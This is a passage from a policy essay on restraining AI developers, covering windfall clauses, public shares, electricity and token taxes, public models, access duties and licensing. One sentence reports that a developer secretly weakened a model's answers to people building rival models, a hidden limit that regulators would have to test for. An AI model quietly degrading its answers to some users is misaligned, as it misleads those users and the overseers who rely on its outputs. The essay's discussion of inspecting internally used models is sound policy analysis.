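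Suppose a developer owes $100 billion. If it refuses to pay, it will spend $5 billion on lawyers and face a 40% chance of having to pay anyway. Refusing costs $45 billion on average, which is less than the $100 billion it owes. With the same legal fees, a developer that cares only about money will refuse unless it thinks its chance of losing in court is above 95%. The law student suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that money can't replace.

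A developer that needed no money could avoid paying even more simply. If its AI and robots made most of what it wanted, it could stop selling and never report a windfall. Even if it did pay, the payment would share its wealth without restraining what it did with its AI.

### Should the public own part of the developers?

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). The government would get votes and equal representation on each board, so it could block decisions that hurt the public. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

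OpenAI has offered something much smaller. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* reports that the company discussed donating 1% to 5% of its shares to start a "Public Wealth Fund" for citizens. OpenAI and the government had not agreed on final terms that summer. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman also suggested that all leading AI companies give up 5%.

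At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, a 5% stake is worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. A 50% stake would be worth about $1,800 each. People could not spend either sum unless the fund sold shares or the company paid dividends. Scott Stanford complains in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that all these plans leave the shares with the government instead of paying the public.

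Votes would matter more than dividends for restraining a developer, and a 5% stake brings few votes. Even half the ordinary shares wouldn't outvote Anthropic's founders. The law would have to override the company's share classes as well as take its stock.

The main objection is that a government that owns shares will want them to rise. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, expect such a government to relax regulations and suppress competition to protect its investment. They note that Norway's oil fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has not made them greener. They also suspect that AI billionaires accept the idea because they expect favourable policies in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting protection from regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

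Spreading the shares among many owners would reduce this conflict but also divide the votes. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some public pension funds already stand to gain from Anthropic's rise. Their members share in the profits without any real say over the company.

### Taxes and a public alternative

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax the companies and influence their conduct separately. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax data centres' electricity use, and a similar tax on tokens. Unlike a tax on profits, an electricity tax would still raise money from a developer that sold nothing and used all its AI itself. A token tax would too, if it counted the developer's own use.

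An electricity tax would have to be high to support many people. Data centres drawing 100 gigawatts all year would use 876 billion kilowatt-hours. Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion, or 39 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly four times a typical electricity price of 10 cents. A reader of the essay objected that big technology companies already avoid most taxes. Data centres are harder to move abroad than profits, although a developer could build its next one elsewhere. Careful and reckless developers would also pay the same rate.

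Schneier and Nathan Sanders want governments to influence private developers' conduct by building and running their own AI models, which those developers would have to match to win customers. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public servants and university researchers built. It is far more transparent than the leading commercial models but can't seriously compete with them on performance. A better public model would make exit easier by giving dissatisfied customers somewhere to go, but losing them would still not hurt a developer that needed no customers.

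### Duties to offer access, and licences

Governments could require developers to offer outsiders their best models on fair terms. The telephone company AT&T accepted a similar obligation in 1956, when it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly for free. But American courts have since become wary of forcing companies to help their rivals, partly because a company that must share its inventions has less reason to invest in them.

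A duty of this kind might have helped Cursor, the coding tool that lost access to OpenAI's models in November 2026. Drago and Laine had praised Cursor the year before for keeping the human "firmly in the driver's seat", but the tool still depended on models from a few developers.

Access is also hard to regulate. Anthropic at first secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to people building rival models, and a regulator would have to test for hidden limits like this. The regulator would also have to let developers withhold dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but developers would then be tempted to call their models' most profitable abilities dangerous.

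Licences could restrain a developer more directly. A state could forbid companies to train or run the most capable systems without permission, then withdraw permission from those that broke the rules. The force of that threat would depend on how much the controller valued using the AI (V in the earlier inequality for suppliers' refusals, q × V > B), not on how much it valued money. Licences are therefore the best fit for a developer that no longer needs money.

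Aviation shows both the strength of this approach and its main weakness. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, American regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and kept it out of service for 20 months, regardless of what Boeing's customers and shareholders wanted. But before the crashes, the regulators had left much of the safety checking to Boeing. Regulators would also find it much harder to monitor an AI model running inside its developer's own data centre than an aircraft, and a licence that covered only sales would not cover such a model.

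Drago and Laine distrust central control over who may build AI, because the authorities might keep that power for themselves. They point out that even PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such control, admits it could create "a single point of failure". Officials might also use a licence to punish a cautious developer. Judge Lin found that the government had illegally tried to punish Anthropic by other means. Clear grounds for withdrawing a licence and a quick appeal to the courts would reduce that risk, but they would not help if the state depended on the developer so much that it could not shut it down.

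### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine would rather preserve employers' and governments' dependence on people than replace it. They want companies to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that employers and governments still gain from investing in people. They favour cheap models that people can run on their own computers and adapt with knowledge that big developers lack. Later, each person might have AI agents that follow their judgment and earn them an income, which the state would tax.

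They would support this with laws that ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, along with campaign finance reform, action against corruption and faster courts. If people stopped being economically useful anyway, a public fund could own part of the most automated companies and pay citizens a fixed share. They also want better defences against AI-assisted pandemics and hacking, because a catastrophe would create pressure to put AI under central control.

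The plan doesn't depend on a regulator forcing developers to cooperate, but the tools it favours have to compete with AI that does the whole job, which employers will choose if it is cheaper and good enough. Drago and Laine admit that their approach can't last forever, but in April 2025 they expected people to keep an advantage in vague, context-heavy work for at least a few years. AI agents have since improved so quickly at freelance projects that this advantage may soon disappear.

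### Do the terms have to be fixed now?

*The Windfall Clause* proposes that companies commit to sharing a windfall before any of them has a serious prospect of one, because the commitment costs least then. If a company sees a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall and promises to give away half, it gives up $5 billion on average. Once the chance reaches 50%, the same promise costs $250 billion. Investors' bargaining power is another argument for committing early, because a developer no longer has to listen to their conditions once it can fund itself.

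OpenAI made an early promise of this kind when it capped investors' earnings. As Drago and Laine note, the cap was meant to ensure that profits above a certain level went to the world. OpenAI removed it in 2025, when it badly needed capital and investors used their bargaining power against the promise. Under the terms of that year's funding round, led by SoftBank, the total could fall from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

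Customers and investors have rarely used exit for safety. Customers have obtained lower prices and the return of an old model, and they may have helped to change a few clauses in OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in November 2026 even though its founders kept a majority of the general vote.

Acting early makes sense, but customers and investors are unlikely to set the terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025 because it needed their approval to restructure. A developer with unlimited money would still have needed that approval. Legislatures also have power over developers that don't need money, but they could lose it if they wait until their governments depend on a developer for tax revenue or weapons.

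Early rules can also target the wrong uses, since nobody yet knows which uses of highly capable AI will cause the most trouble. Lawmakers can adjust tax rates and licence details later, but some powers are worth securing first. One is the right to inspect models that a developer uses only internally, because a state that already relies on those models may be reluctant to start demanding inspections.
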